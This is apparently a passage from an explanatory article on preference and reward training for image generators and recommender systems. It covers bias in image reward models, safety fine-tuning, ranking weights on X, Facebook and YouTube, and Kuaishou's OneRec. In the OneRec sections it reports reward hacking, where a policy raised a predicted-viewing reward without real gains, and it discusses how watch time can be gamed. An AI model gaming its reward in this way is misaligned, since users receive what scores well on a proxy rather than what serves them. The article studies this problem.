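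The bias can override a user's request. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, which raises a reward by adjusting the starting noise without changing the generator's weights. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, a classifier's average attractiveness score for the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In separate fine-tuning runs on two older generators, faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

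One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the predicted attractiveness from the score. This cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 for HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Mannering and colleagues tested the corrected scores but not a generator trained on them.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO in *Bias at the End of the Score* to test for sexualised content and changes of race. When they optimised for PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 points for men. To test for changes of race, they searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then optimised the image for a higher reward. Of the people who did not look White at the start, a classifier labelled 89% as White after optimisation for HPS, 76%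 for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Nearly all who looked White at the start still did afterwards. Because ReNO leaves the generator's weights frozen, these results show the direction in which a reward changes images, but not how much fine-tuning would change a generator.

The team also scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For images of occupations, the reward models also tended to give higher scores to whichever gender makes up most of the US workers in that occupation.

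However, audits that use generated faces can mislead. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) lightened or darkened only the skin in each image. On generated faces, the LAION predictor scored darker skin higher. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, about one level of the six-level Fitzpatrick classification. On 210 real photographs, the shift was only 0.2 degrees, which could be due to chance, and the predictor mostly penalised changes from the original in either direction. With HPS v2, the shift was 14 degrees darker on generated faces but 4 degrees lighter on real photographs. PickScore scored slightly darker skin higher in both tests.

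Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, so Xu's results do not contradict those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. But the matched images in their audit were also synthetic, and nobody has yet shown that its racial rankings hold for real photographs.

### Separating old bias from new

A fine-tuned image model that draws mostly men may have already done so before preference training. To find out, a developer has to give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, which don't mention gender or ethnicity, and compare the people in the images.

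In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from the human choices to the finished model. They used a video generator but trained it with reward models for still images. When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, the raters for HPD v2 favoured men in 18 of 26 activities. Pick-a-Pic users favoured women in 11 of 18, which could easily be chance. The reward models differed more clearly. HPS v2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, while PickScore scored women 0.12 higher. CLIP, the network both started from, scored women 0.07 higher, so the bias towards men in HPS v2.0 came from preference training.

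The team then fine-tuned the same video generator on each reward. Converting their gender index into percentages gives:

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |

Most of the imbalance was already in the original model. HPS v2.0 made it worse, and the other two rewards reduced it. None of them increased ethnic variety much. Two videos of the same activity had a 14% chance of showing people from different ethnic groups before fine-tuning, and a 10% to 15% chance afterward.

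A neutral reward would not have corrected the imbalance either. Under a KL penalty, outputs with equal scores keep their original proportions, so a 90/10 split between men and women stays 90/10. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on 2.94 million pairs in which the image of a woman was always preferred. Fine-tuning on it lowered the share of men to 65%. Because this reward has no target ratio, enough training could push the generator past an even split.

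### Rewarding an even split

A parity reward does have a target. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with a reward that depends on a batch of images instead of a single one. For each prompt, the generator made 16 images, and a classifier sorted the people in them into four skin tones. The reward was minus the distance from an even split:

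distance = √[ Σ (share of images in each category − 1/4)² ]

If the 16 images fall into skin-tone groups of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the distance from an even split is 0.31. An even split gives 0, and 16 people with the same skin tone give 0.87. The team took the training prompts from captions of Pinterest images, after removing captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

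Zhang and colleagues also trained one model on ImageReward alone, and another on ImageReward, parity and a reward for drawing the requested objects.

| Fine-tuned on | ImageReward score (higher is better) | Distance from parity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone parity | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| All three rewards | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Preference training alone made the skin tones less varied than in the original model. Adding the parity reward made them more varied than in the original and kept most of the gain in ImageReward score. Training on parity alone made the images score worse than before.

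Even the best result is far from an even split. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since a generator that draws all four tones with equal probability would still average about 0.2 on batches of 16. The reward also depends on the classifier. Lighting affects estimates of skin tone, which is one reason Abdel Magid and colleagues did not use them, according to Xu. A generator might therefore get some of the reward by changing the lighting. Someone also has to choose the target. An even split over four categories is easy to compute, but it does not match the population of any particular country, and it covers neither gender nor age.

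### Training for one user

Parity makes the default more varied, but it does not help a user who wants style B every time. Personalised preference training gives the generator information about that user. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Diffusion-DPO in which each preference pair comes with a list of numbers representing the person who made the choice. The policy and the reference model both take this list as an extra input, and the loss is otherwise unchanged. Choices by people who like A then mostly affect the images that similar people get, and the same goes for B. In the two-style example, a model that identified every user's taste correctly could please everyone instead of 60%.

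The method needs enough choices from each person to outweigh the noise in individual choices. Someone who picks their favourite style 70% of the time will pick the other style more often in about one in ten sets of nine choices. Pooling data from similar users reduces this noise but brings back some of the averaging that personalisation was meant to avoid.

The default can also reappear within one person's images. A user who chooses A in 60% of comparisons may like both styles, but strong training on those choices would produce almost only A. If the choices favour young or light-skinned faces, a personalised model will learn that preference too. An auditor then has to test the model with many user profiles, since there is no longer a single default to inspect. The service also has to store a record of each user's taste, which may reveal more than the user intended to share.

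### Preference pairs for safety

Preference pairs can also teach a generator to avoid harmful images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method they first released as SafetyDPO, made the pairs without human raters:

1. A language model lists 723 harmful concepts in categories such as violence and hate, and writes prompts about them.
2. It rewrites each prompt to remove the harmful part and change as little else as possible.
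3. The generator makes an image for each version.
4. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on the harmful prompt, with the harmless image marked as preferred.
5. It also trains on the harmless prompt with the same image preferred, so that the generator keeps following ordinary requests.

Harm often depends on context. A knife is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in one of someone threatening another person. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained one add-on for all the concepts, results got worse as the number of concepts grew, so they trained a separate add-on, called a LoRA, for each category. They then merged the LoRAs by keeping, for each neuron, the version that most often responded most strongly to harmful prompts. They report that the merged model outperformed earlier methods on many benchmarks while covering about seven times as many concepts.

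The usual measure is Inappropriate Probability, the share of generated images that an automatic checker flags. The result depends heavily on the checker. For I2P, a public set of risky prompts, the AlignGuard paper reports 36% before any safety training, while Lei and colleagues, who used a vision-language model as the checker, report 78%. Some of that gap may come from different generators. Images generated from ordinary COCO photo captions were flagged 6% and 12.5% of the time in the two papers, so some flags are probably false alarms. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. PickScore sexualised women more than men, so a developer should report the rate separately for each group.

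Training on safety pairs has the same weaknesses as other DPO training. *VCE* (2025) reports that applying DPO directly to autoregressive image generators can make fine-tuning unstable. The pairs also cover only the concepts that the language model listed. Later fine-tuning, even for an unrelated purpose, can undo safety training.

A single safety standard also raises the question of whose judgement it reflects. A medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want blocked. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a generator with different limits for different users. They invented 1,000 user profiles and used GPT-4.1-mini to infer each user's limits from details such as age, religion and mental health. If a profile allows a category, the harmful image is marked as preferred for that user during training. The adjustable categories include hate and self-harm, while illegal content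 stays blocked for everyone. This could spare some users needless blocking, but a wrong guess about someone's limits would train the generator to show that person images they need to avoid.

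## Choosing the signals a recommender learns from

Developers of image generators have to recruit people to judge pictures, but users of a recommender produce feedback just by using it. A large service records billions of clicks, viewing times, likes and complaints. Its developers decide which of these to predict and how much weight to give each, and the feed then favours the items with the highest weighted totals.

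### What each signal records

| Signal | Amount of data | What distorts it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | Small | People mostly rate things they chose, and may rate what they admire above what they enjoy | Items they never tried |
| Click | Very large | Position on the screen; misleading titles and pictures | Whether the item was any good |
| Watch time | Very large | Video length; autoplay; viewers who fall asleep | Whether the time was well spent |
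| Like | Large | Habit; loyalty to the author | People who read without reacting |
| Reply | Small | Anger and argument | Whether the person wanted to see the post |
| Share | Small | Sharing to mock or to warn | Things people enjoy privately |
| "Not interested" | Very small | Few people use the button | Mild boredom |
| Survey answer | Very small | Who answers, and the wording | Nearly all views |
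| Return visit | Small, and late | Habit, notifications, outside events | Which recommendation brought the person back |

A click depends on where an item appeared as well as on what it was. Suppose half of users look at the first item in a list, a tenth look at the last one, and 20% of those who look at either item click it. The logged click rates are then 10% and 2%. A model that uses these rates uncorrected will treat the first item as five times as good and keep it at the top, where it gets more clicks. Dividing each rate by the share of users who looked gives 20% for both items. The service has to estimate that share, for example by shuffling a small fraction of its lists.

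Watch time has a similar problem, because it favours long videos. Someone who watches a 30-second clip to the end adds 30 seconds, and someone who gives up on a ten-minute lecture after a minute adds 60. Counting the share watched gives 100% and 10%, which favours short clips instead. A fairer method compares a video only with others of about the same length, as the Chinese video company Kuaishou does in its OneRec-V2 system.

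People reply to posts that annoy them as well as posts they like, so a reply isn't always a sign of interest, even though it takes more effort than a click. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but were where users' behaviour departed from their stated values.

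Surveys and return visits come closer to what a developer wants to know, but they are rare and hard to interpret. People who have given up on a service never see its survey. A user may return because of a football match, and if they saw 200 items the week before, the log doesn't show which of them led to the visit.

### From star ratings to surveys

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers of 17,770 films, or about 1.2% of the possible customer-film pairs. A team won in 2009, but by then Netflix was moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, and could record what people played and when they stopped. Its engineers wrote in 2012 that the winning entry's extra accuracy did not seem worth the work of deploying it. In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars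 with a thumbs up or down, which brought in 200% more ratings in a test. The company said customers gave documentaries five stars and silly comedies three, but watched the comedies more often.

YouTube originally optimised its recommendations for clicks, which favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time didn't distinguish between time viewers enjoyed and time they regretted, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It calls the time they spend on videos with four or five stars "valued watchtime". YouTube used the newer signals alongside clicks and watch time.

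In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the feed's ranking counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction as 5 and a significant comment as 30. After the change, Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more negative material because the feed favoured it.

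That evidence is suggestive, but parties may have had other reasons to turn negative in those years. Facebook's change to a single weight gave a clearer result. The Washington Post reported that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. So a service can sometimes drop a harmful signal without losing much engagement, although the result for one emoji may not hold for comments or reshares.

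### The sum that ranks a feed

Feeds usually combine these signals as X does, by multiplying the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adding up the results.

In 2023, Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish the weights its recommendation algorithm gives to different user responses, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights from Twitter's repository. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Negative feedback counted −74 and a report −369. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website about the formula, gives the same figures for likes and replies.

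Take one post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another with chances of 2% and 5%:

- The first scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185.
- The second scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685.

The second post ranks higher although the user is far less likely to like it. In this example, it would rank higher as long as a reply counted for more than two likes. A 0.7% chance of negative feedback on the second post would reverse the order by lowering its score by 0.518 to 0.167, just below the first post's score.

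Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking this sum produces, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. The ratios changed quickly. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early reading, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, compared with 13.5 in the later list. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release.

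Narayanan also noted that Twitter, citing privacy, withheld the trained models that estimate the probabilities and the user data behind them. Outsiders could therefore see how much a reply counted in the formula, but not why a particular post reached a particular person.

### What X has published since

X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Researchers objected in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code still did not show them how X works. The working weights followed on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights were −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting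 the author, −31.2 for blocking and −234 for a report.

X's weights multiply the probability of each action, not the number of times it happens. X added a note to the code explaining this the day after some readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight would have almost no effect. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the report subtracts 0.023. A large weight may therefore mean only that an action is rare, not that X cares about it more.

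X then adjusts the sum. Each further post by the same author counts for less, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow count three quarters as much. According to Antipov, negative reactions affect the ranking only if the person reacting saw the post in their home feed. This makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link and reporting it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, is more cautious, noting that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or the training data.

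The August formula also counts the time a user spends on a post. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a term, because people may stare at trashy posts that they would never like or share. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 per second. If the model predicts raw seconds, a post expected to hold someone for 20 seconds adds 0.08 to its score, as much as from a 16% chance of a like.

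Replies have caused X the most trouble. Nikita Bier, formerly its head of product, told users that the part of the model that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He said X had given that part a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR's reading of the code is different. It found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, for original posts only, which makes the weight four times as large. Applied to the two example posts, the August weights give:

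| | 10% like, 1% reply | 2% like, 5% reply |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| X, August 2026, users who follow each other | 0.25 | 1.01 |

A stranger's provocative post now competes with friends' posts that get four times as much ranking credit for the same chance of a reply. That could plausibly reduce ragebait, but X has not published the measurements behind Bier's figure.

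The weights have kept changing. In December 2026, a like counted 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. Since August, the penalty has grown in absolute terms and relative to copying a link, which still counts 20, but it has shrunk relative to a like, from 86 likes to 79. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count. The public code omits the last switch in that process, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force.

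### Learning from rare signals

If a service shows a billion videos, asks viewers to rate one in every 10,000 and gets answers to a tenth of its questions, it collects 10,000 answers. That is far too few to rank videos for each user directly, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict how other viewers would have answered. The ranking can then use a predicted rating for every view.

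YouTube tests the model on survey answers held out of training, which shows whether it can predict the opinions of people who answer surveys. If viewers who regret the time they spent watching tend to close the survey without answering, they are missing from both the training data and the test, and the model may overestimate their satisfaction. A model whose inputs are mostly clicks and viewing time will also tend to predict high satisfaction wherever engagement is high, which is the assumption the surveys were meant to correct.

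Another approach is to judge a whole stretch of someone's use at once. Xue and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, learned a reward from comparisons between users' histories. The method resembles the training of an image reward model:

1. Take two histories, each a series of recommendations and the user's responses.
2. Record which one looks better for the long term.
3. Have the reward model score every recommendation, and add up the scores in each history.
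4. Put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until it predicts the recorded choices.

Suppose the model gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 to the recommendations in one history, and 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 to those in the other. The totals are 1.3 and 0.3, so the predicted chance of choosing the first history is 73%. If the recorded choice was the second, training lowers the scores in the first history and raises those in the second. Over many comparisons, the model learns which kinds of recommendation tend to appear in the better histories. Its scores give a training algorithm a reward for each recommendation, even though nobody judged any of them separately.

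Xue and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons and reported better results than earlier methods on every task they tried. They tested the policies on recorded data, without live users. They suggest that crowd workers could supply the comparisons, but a script made the choices in their experiments, so the results show that the method can recover a known rule. People might find the comparisons harder to make, because a log of someone's activity doesn't show whether they were glad they did it.

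Pinterest, where users collect pictures called Pins, wanted to increase return visits, so it looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for what distinguished those who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% made that change. Given one person who did and one who did not, the researchers' model could identify the one who did about two-thirds of the time.

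When the team compared clicks on Pins with each person's own past totals, more clicks went with more return visits. After the team adjusted for how many Pins the person had seen, more clicks went with fewer return visits. Light interest in many topics showed the same reversal. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins predicted return visits under both measures. People who browse a lot click a lot, so a raw count of clicks partly measures how much a service has shown them.

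The team turned these findings into three rewards.

**Deeper sessions.** The recommender credits a Pin for what the user does after opening it, with less credit for later actions. If a save or download counts 1 at the first step and each later step multiplies the credit by 0.9, then a save at the second step and a download at the fifth give 0.9 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.56.

Pinterest takes credit away from a Pin after a shallow view, in which the user opens the Pin, closes it almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards. The limit was first set at one second for everybody. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period non-core users became less active. A second version lowered the limit to half a second for non-core users and kept it at one second for core users, and the decline did not recur.

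**New interests.** A Pin counts double in training if the user engages with it and it is unlike anything in their established interests.

Pinterest tested the rewards on its home feed for three to four weeks, with 1.5% of traffic in each experiment. A session is successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
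|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Shallow views | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

These effects are small but statistically significant. The reward for deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%, and the penalty for shallow views reduced how often people hid or reported Pins. Nearly all the other outcomes measure use, and the team did not ask users whether they were more satisfied. The reward for new interests also makes the usual figures harder to interpret, because it rewards the system for drawing people towards things they had not shown an interest in. Some of the rise in saves may therefore come from a preference shift.

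## Training a recommender on user feedback

Training a recommender to predict the next click ignores everything that happens after the click. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the rewards over a session of recommended music. A like earns 1 point, and listening earns up to 0.1, in proportion to the share of the track heard. Each track counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

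Suppose a user likes track A and hears it to the end, but then immediately skips the next two tracks and leaves. Starting with A earns 1.1. If the user instead started with track B, they would finish it without liking it, then like and finish the next two tracks. Starting with B earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1 ≈ 1.98. Training on the immediate reward therefore favours A, while training on the session reward favours B. But session rewards are noisier, because the total also depends on the later tracks and on chance.

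### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) brought this approach to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE is an old policy-gradient algorithm, and DDPO's basic update for image generators has the same form. A neural network summarises a user's history as a list of numbers, and the policy turns that list into a probability for each of several million videos. The policy only proposed candidates and did not run the whole recommender (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

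The team could not let the policy try out videos and learn from the responses straight away. It had to learn from logs of what earlier versions and other recommenders had shown, which contain many reactions to the videos those systems favoured and few to the rest. The correction is to weight each logged recommendation by a ratio of probabilities:

update = (p_new / p_old) × R × ∇ log p_new

Here p_new and p_old are the chances that the new policy and the old system would show this video to this user, and R is the total reward from that point on, with later rewards discounted.

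For example, suppose the old system showed video A on 500 of 1,000 visits and video B on 50. The average reward per showing was 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so the total reward in the log is 50 for A and 10 for B. If the new policy would show each video on 20% of visits, the ratios are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 for B. The corrected totals, 20 for A and 40 for B, are the expected rewards over 1,000 visits under the new policy.

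The ratios can become very large. If the old system had shown a video once in 10,000 visits, that one log entry would get a weight of 2,000. An exact correction also multiplies in the ratios for all later recommendations in the session, so ten ratios of 2 would give a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current recommendation, which introduced a small bias but greatly reduced the noise. They also had to estimate p_old, because they did not control all of the old systems and some of those systems always made the same choice. To do this, they trained a second output layer to predict what the old systems had shown.

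A further correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. If the policy draws K videos, a video with probability p on each draw appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Training on this probability instead of p multiplies the update by K(1 − p)^(K−1). With K = 10, the multiplier is 9.9 for a video with a probability of 0.001 and 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.5. Training therefore barely raises the probability of a video that is already almost certain to appear, and raises others instead. In live experiments on YouTube, this version gave significantly better recommendations than the standard correction, judged by signals such as clicks and watch time.

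Chen and colleagues decided against keeping each new policy close to the old one, as a KL penalty does, because YouTube's catalogue and its users' behaviour change too quickly.

In 2026, Matveev and colleagues kept several of the ratios instead of discarding all but one. On Yambda-5B, a public dataset of music listening, they estimated a higher session reward for their approach than for models trained to predict the next track. They had no live users, so they based the estimate on a model of how users respond, combined with the same kind of reweighting. The estimate is unbiased if either the user model or the estimate of p_old is exactly right, but in practice both contain errors.

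### Items as short sequences of tokens

Generative recommenders made it easier to borrow training methods from language models. The best-documented example is OneRec, from the video company Kuaishou. Its catalogue has billions of videos, too many to give each its own token, so OneRec identifies each video by a sequence of three:

1. A network turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and pictures into a list of numbers. Training brings together videos that appeal to the same users.
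2. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into 8,192 groups. The group gives the first token.
3. The program subtracts the group's centre from the video's list and clusters what remains, which gives the second token. It repeats this for the third.

If each video were described by a single number instead of a list, a video at 137 might get the tokens for 100, 40 and −3, in that order, because those values add up to 137. Videos with similar content tend to share their first tokens, so the model can apply what it has learned about one video to another.

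The model reads a user's history and generates three tokens that identify a video. The video's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so if those are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the video has a probability of 0.01. This is easier to compute than the probability of a finished image, so DPO and GRPO work on a recommender much as they do on a language model.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with DPO in *OneRec*. A video service shows one list per request, so its logs never record a user choosing between two lists, a problem that makers of chatbots and image generators do not have. They therefore had the model generate 128 lists for a user and trained a reward model on past behaviour to score them. The highest- and lowest-scoring lists became the preference pair, so even DPO relied on a reward model here. The team used DPO on only 1% of the training samples because using 5% took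 five times the computing power and improved the results very little.

### OneRec's learned reward

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version, trained with a variant of GRPO. The reward for this version is the P-Score, a single number that a neural network computes for each user and video. Separate parts of the network predict outcomes such as a click, a long view or a like, and a final part combines their internal results with information about the user. The score can therefore weight likes more heavily for one user than for another, which X's fixed weights cannot do. Kuaishou's engineers still choose how much each outcome counts when they train the network.

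For 1% of users, OneRec's policy generates a group of 512 videos and the reward model scores them. If the new policy has made a video with a negative advantage much more likely than before, standard GRPO doesn't limit the correction, and one large update can destabilise the model. OneRec caps the ratio of new to old probability for these videos slightly above GRPO's usual limit, for example at 1.3 instead of 1.2. It doesn't use a KL penalty, because supervised training on real viewing continues alongside the reinforcement learning and keeps the policy stable.

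**Invalid outputs.** Three tokens with 8,192 options each allow about 550 billion sequences, and most of them match no video. Most of the model's outputs were valid before reinforcement learning, but fewer than half were afterwards. The team attributes this to a squeezing effect, in which training lowers the probability of a low-scoring video and most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. Other valid sequences lose probability until they are hardly more likely than invalid ones.

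The remedy was to add a second reward, for validity. Training picks five of 128 generated sequences at random, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the others, since lowering their probability would cause more squeezing. This brought the share of valid outputs to 95%. Picking the five most likely sequences worked less well. Those five soon became valid every time, but the share of valid sequences among all 128 rose and then fell. In a live test, the validity reward also increased time spent in the app by 0.13%.

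Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of live traffic for a week, in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. With the generator alone, time in the app was about the same as with the old system (up 0.01% and 0.06%, respectively), but likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. When a reward model also selected the best of the generated videos, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes rose too. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the reward model again when recommending videos.

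The team also found signs of reward hacking. In one experiment, the only reward was the predicted chance that a user would properly view a video. Training on videos from the current policy instead of the original model raised that prediction by 5.6%, but time in the app hardly changed, rising from 1.51% to 1.56% above the old system. The team attributed this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". People in these tests also viewed about 14% fewer videos than under the old system, although most of that drop occurred before reinforcement learning. With the P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning increased both time in the app and the number of videos viewed.

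As another side effect, OneRec without a filter showed more videos from content farms, which are accounts that mostly repost clips of uneven quality. The team multiplied the P-Score of such videos by a factor below 1 whenever their share passed a set limit. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.6% and left watch time stable.

Although OneRec uses newer methods, it does not solve the problem that YouTube's REINFORCE recommender addressed. Matveev and colleagues point out that this kind of training aligns the policy with a ranking model rather than optimising long-term reward. The P-Score rates one video at a time, so it would still favour track A in the music example.

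### OneRec-V2's reward from real viewing

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for moving away from a learned reward. Generating and scoring extra video recommendations takes so much computation that OneRec could do it for only 1% of users, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. By then OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the team could train it on users' responses to its own recommendations.

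The new reward is based on how long a user watches a video compared with how long they watched other videos of similar length. Videos are grouped by length, and the groups cover wider ranges as videos get longer. For example, one group might hold videos of 16 to 31 seconds, and the next might hold videos of 32 to 63 seconds.

Suppose a user's past watch times in one group are 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 seconds, and the user watches a new video from that group for 22 seconds. Six of the eight past times are no longer than that, so the new view ranks at 6/8 = 0.75. Training then compares the ranks of all the views in the batch:

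- A view in the top quarter of the batch earns +1.
- A video that the user marks "dislike" earns −1, however long they watched.
- Everything else earns 0.

The 22-second view gets +1 if the cut-off for the top quarter is 0.70, but 0 if other users' views rank higher and the cut-off is 0.80. A video that the user swipes away immediately gets 0, the same as an average video.

Ranking views this way stops long videos and heavy viewers from dominating the reward, but the standard changes as the feed does. If every video became duller and people watched each for half as long, the ranks would fall at first, then gradually return to normal as people's histories filled with shorter times.

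Dislikes made training unstable. When the older system had chosen a video, the team could not recover the probability it had given that video, so they set the ratio of new to old probability to 1. This omits the correction that YouTube's team estimated and makes the update proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives a token. For a disliked video with p = 0.001, the factor is 1,000, even though there is almost no probability left to remove. The team's new algorithm, gradient-bounded policy optimisation, divides by 1 − p instead in such cases, which reduces the factor to about 1.

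Learning from users' reactions to its own recommendations helped the model. When it trained only on videos chosen by the older system, comments fell by about 5% compared with the first OneRec. When a training set of the same size included some of OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% in the main app and 5.1% in Lite.

The team then compared the two kinds of reward in live tests. All three versions in the table use OneRec-V2's more efficient network, which accounts for part of each gain over the first OneRec.

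| Change from the first OneRec | Reward model | Real viewing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Time in app, Lite | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Likes, Lite | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Comments, Lite | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The report concludes that real viewing is better for increasing time in the app, while the reward model is better for increasing interactions. The figures for likes and comments support the conclusion about interactions. But the differences in time, 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, are smaller than the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as statistically significant, so the two rewards may be equally good at increasing time. The version that Kuaishou deployed uses only real viewing, which keeps the system simpler. In a one-week test with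 a longer user history as input, it increased time in the app by 0.47% and 0.74% over the first OneRec.

### Whether direct feedback prevents reward hacking

Rewards from user feedback reduce the risk of reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The OneRec-V2 report says in one place that they reduce the risk, but in another it overstates this, saying that they "can avoid the issue of reward hacking". A reward model can overrate a video that nobody would watch, and a policy trained on its score will learn to recommend such videos. When the reward comes from real viewing, people swipe the video away and the policy gets no reward for it, which corrects the mistake.

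But watch time is still a proxy for what people want. A video that delays a promised surprise until the last second can earn +1 from viewers who feel cheated, unless they press "dislike". The policy would then have raised the reward without giving people what they wanted, and the failure would not come from an error in a learned score. Whether watch time reflects users' interests at all needs to be tested separately.

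A direct reward can also miss harm to things it does not measure. In most of Kuaishou's tests, OneRec-V2 handled only part of each user's requests. When it handled all requests for 1% of traffic, likes, comments, shares and similar actions rose by 10% to 31% over the first OneRec, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Lite. The reward has no term for giving new videos a chance. The new network may also have contributed to the fall, since the test did not separate its effect from the reward's. The OneRec-V2 report lists the problem as a challenge for future work, along with optimising long-term value directly.

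### Shopping, advertising and search

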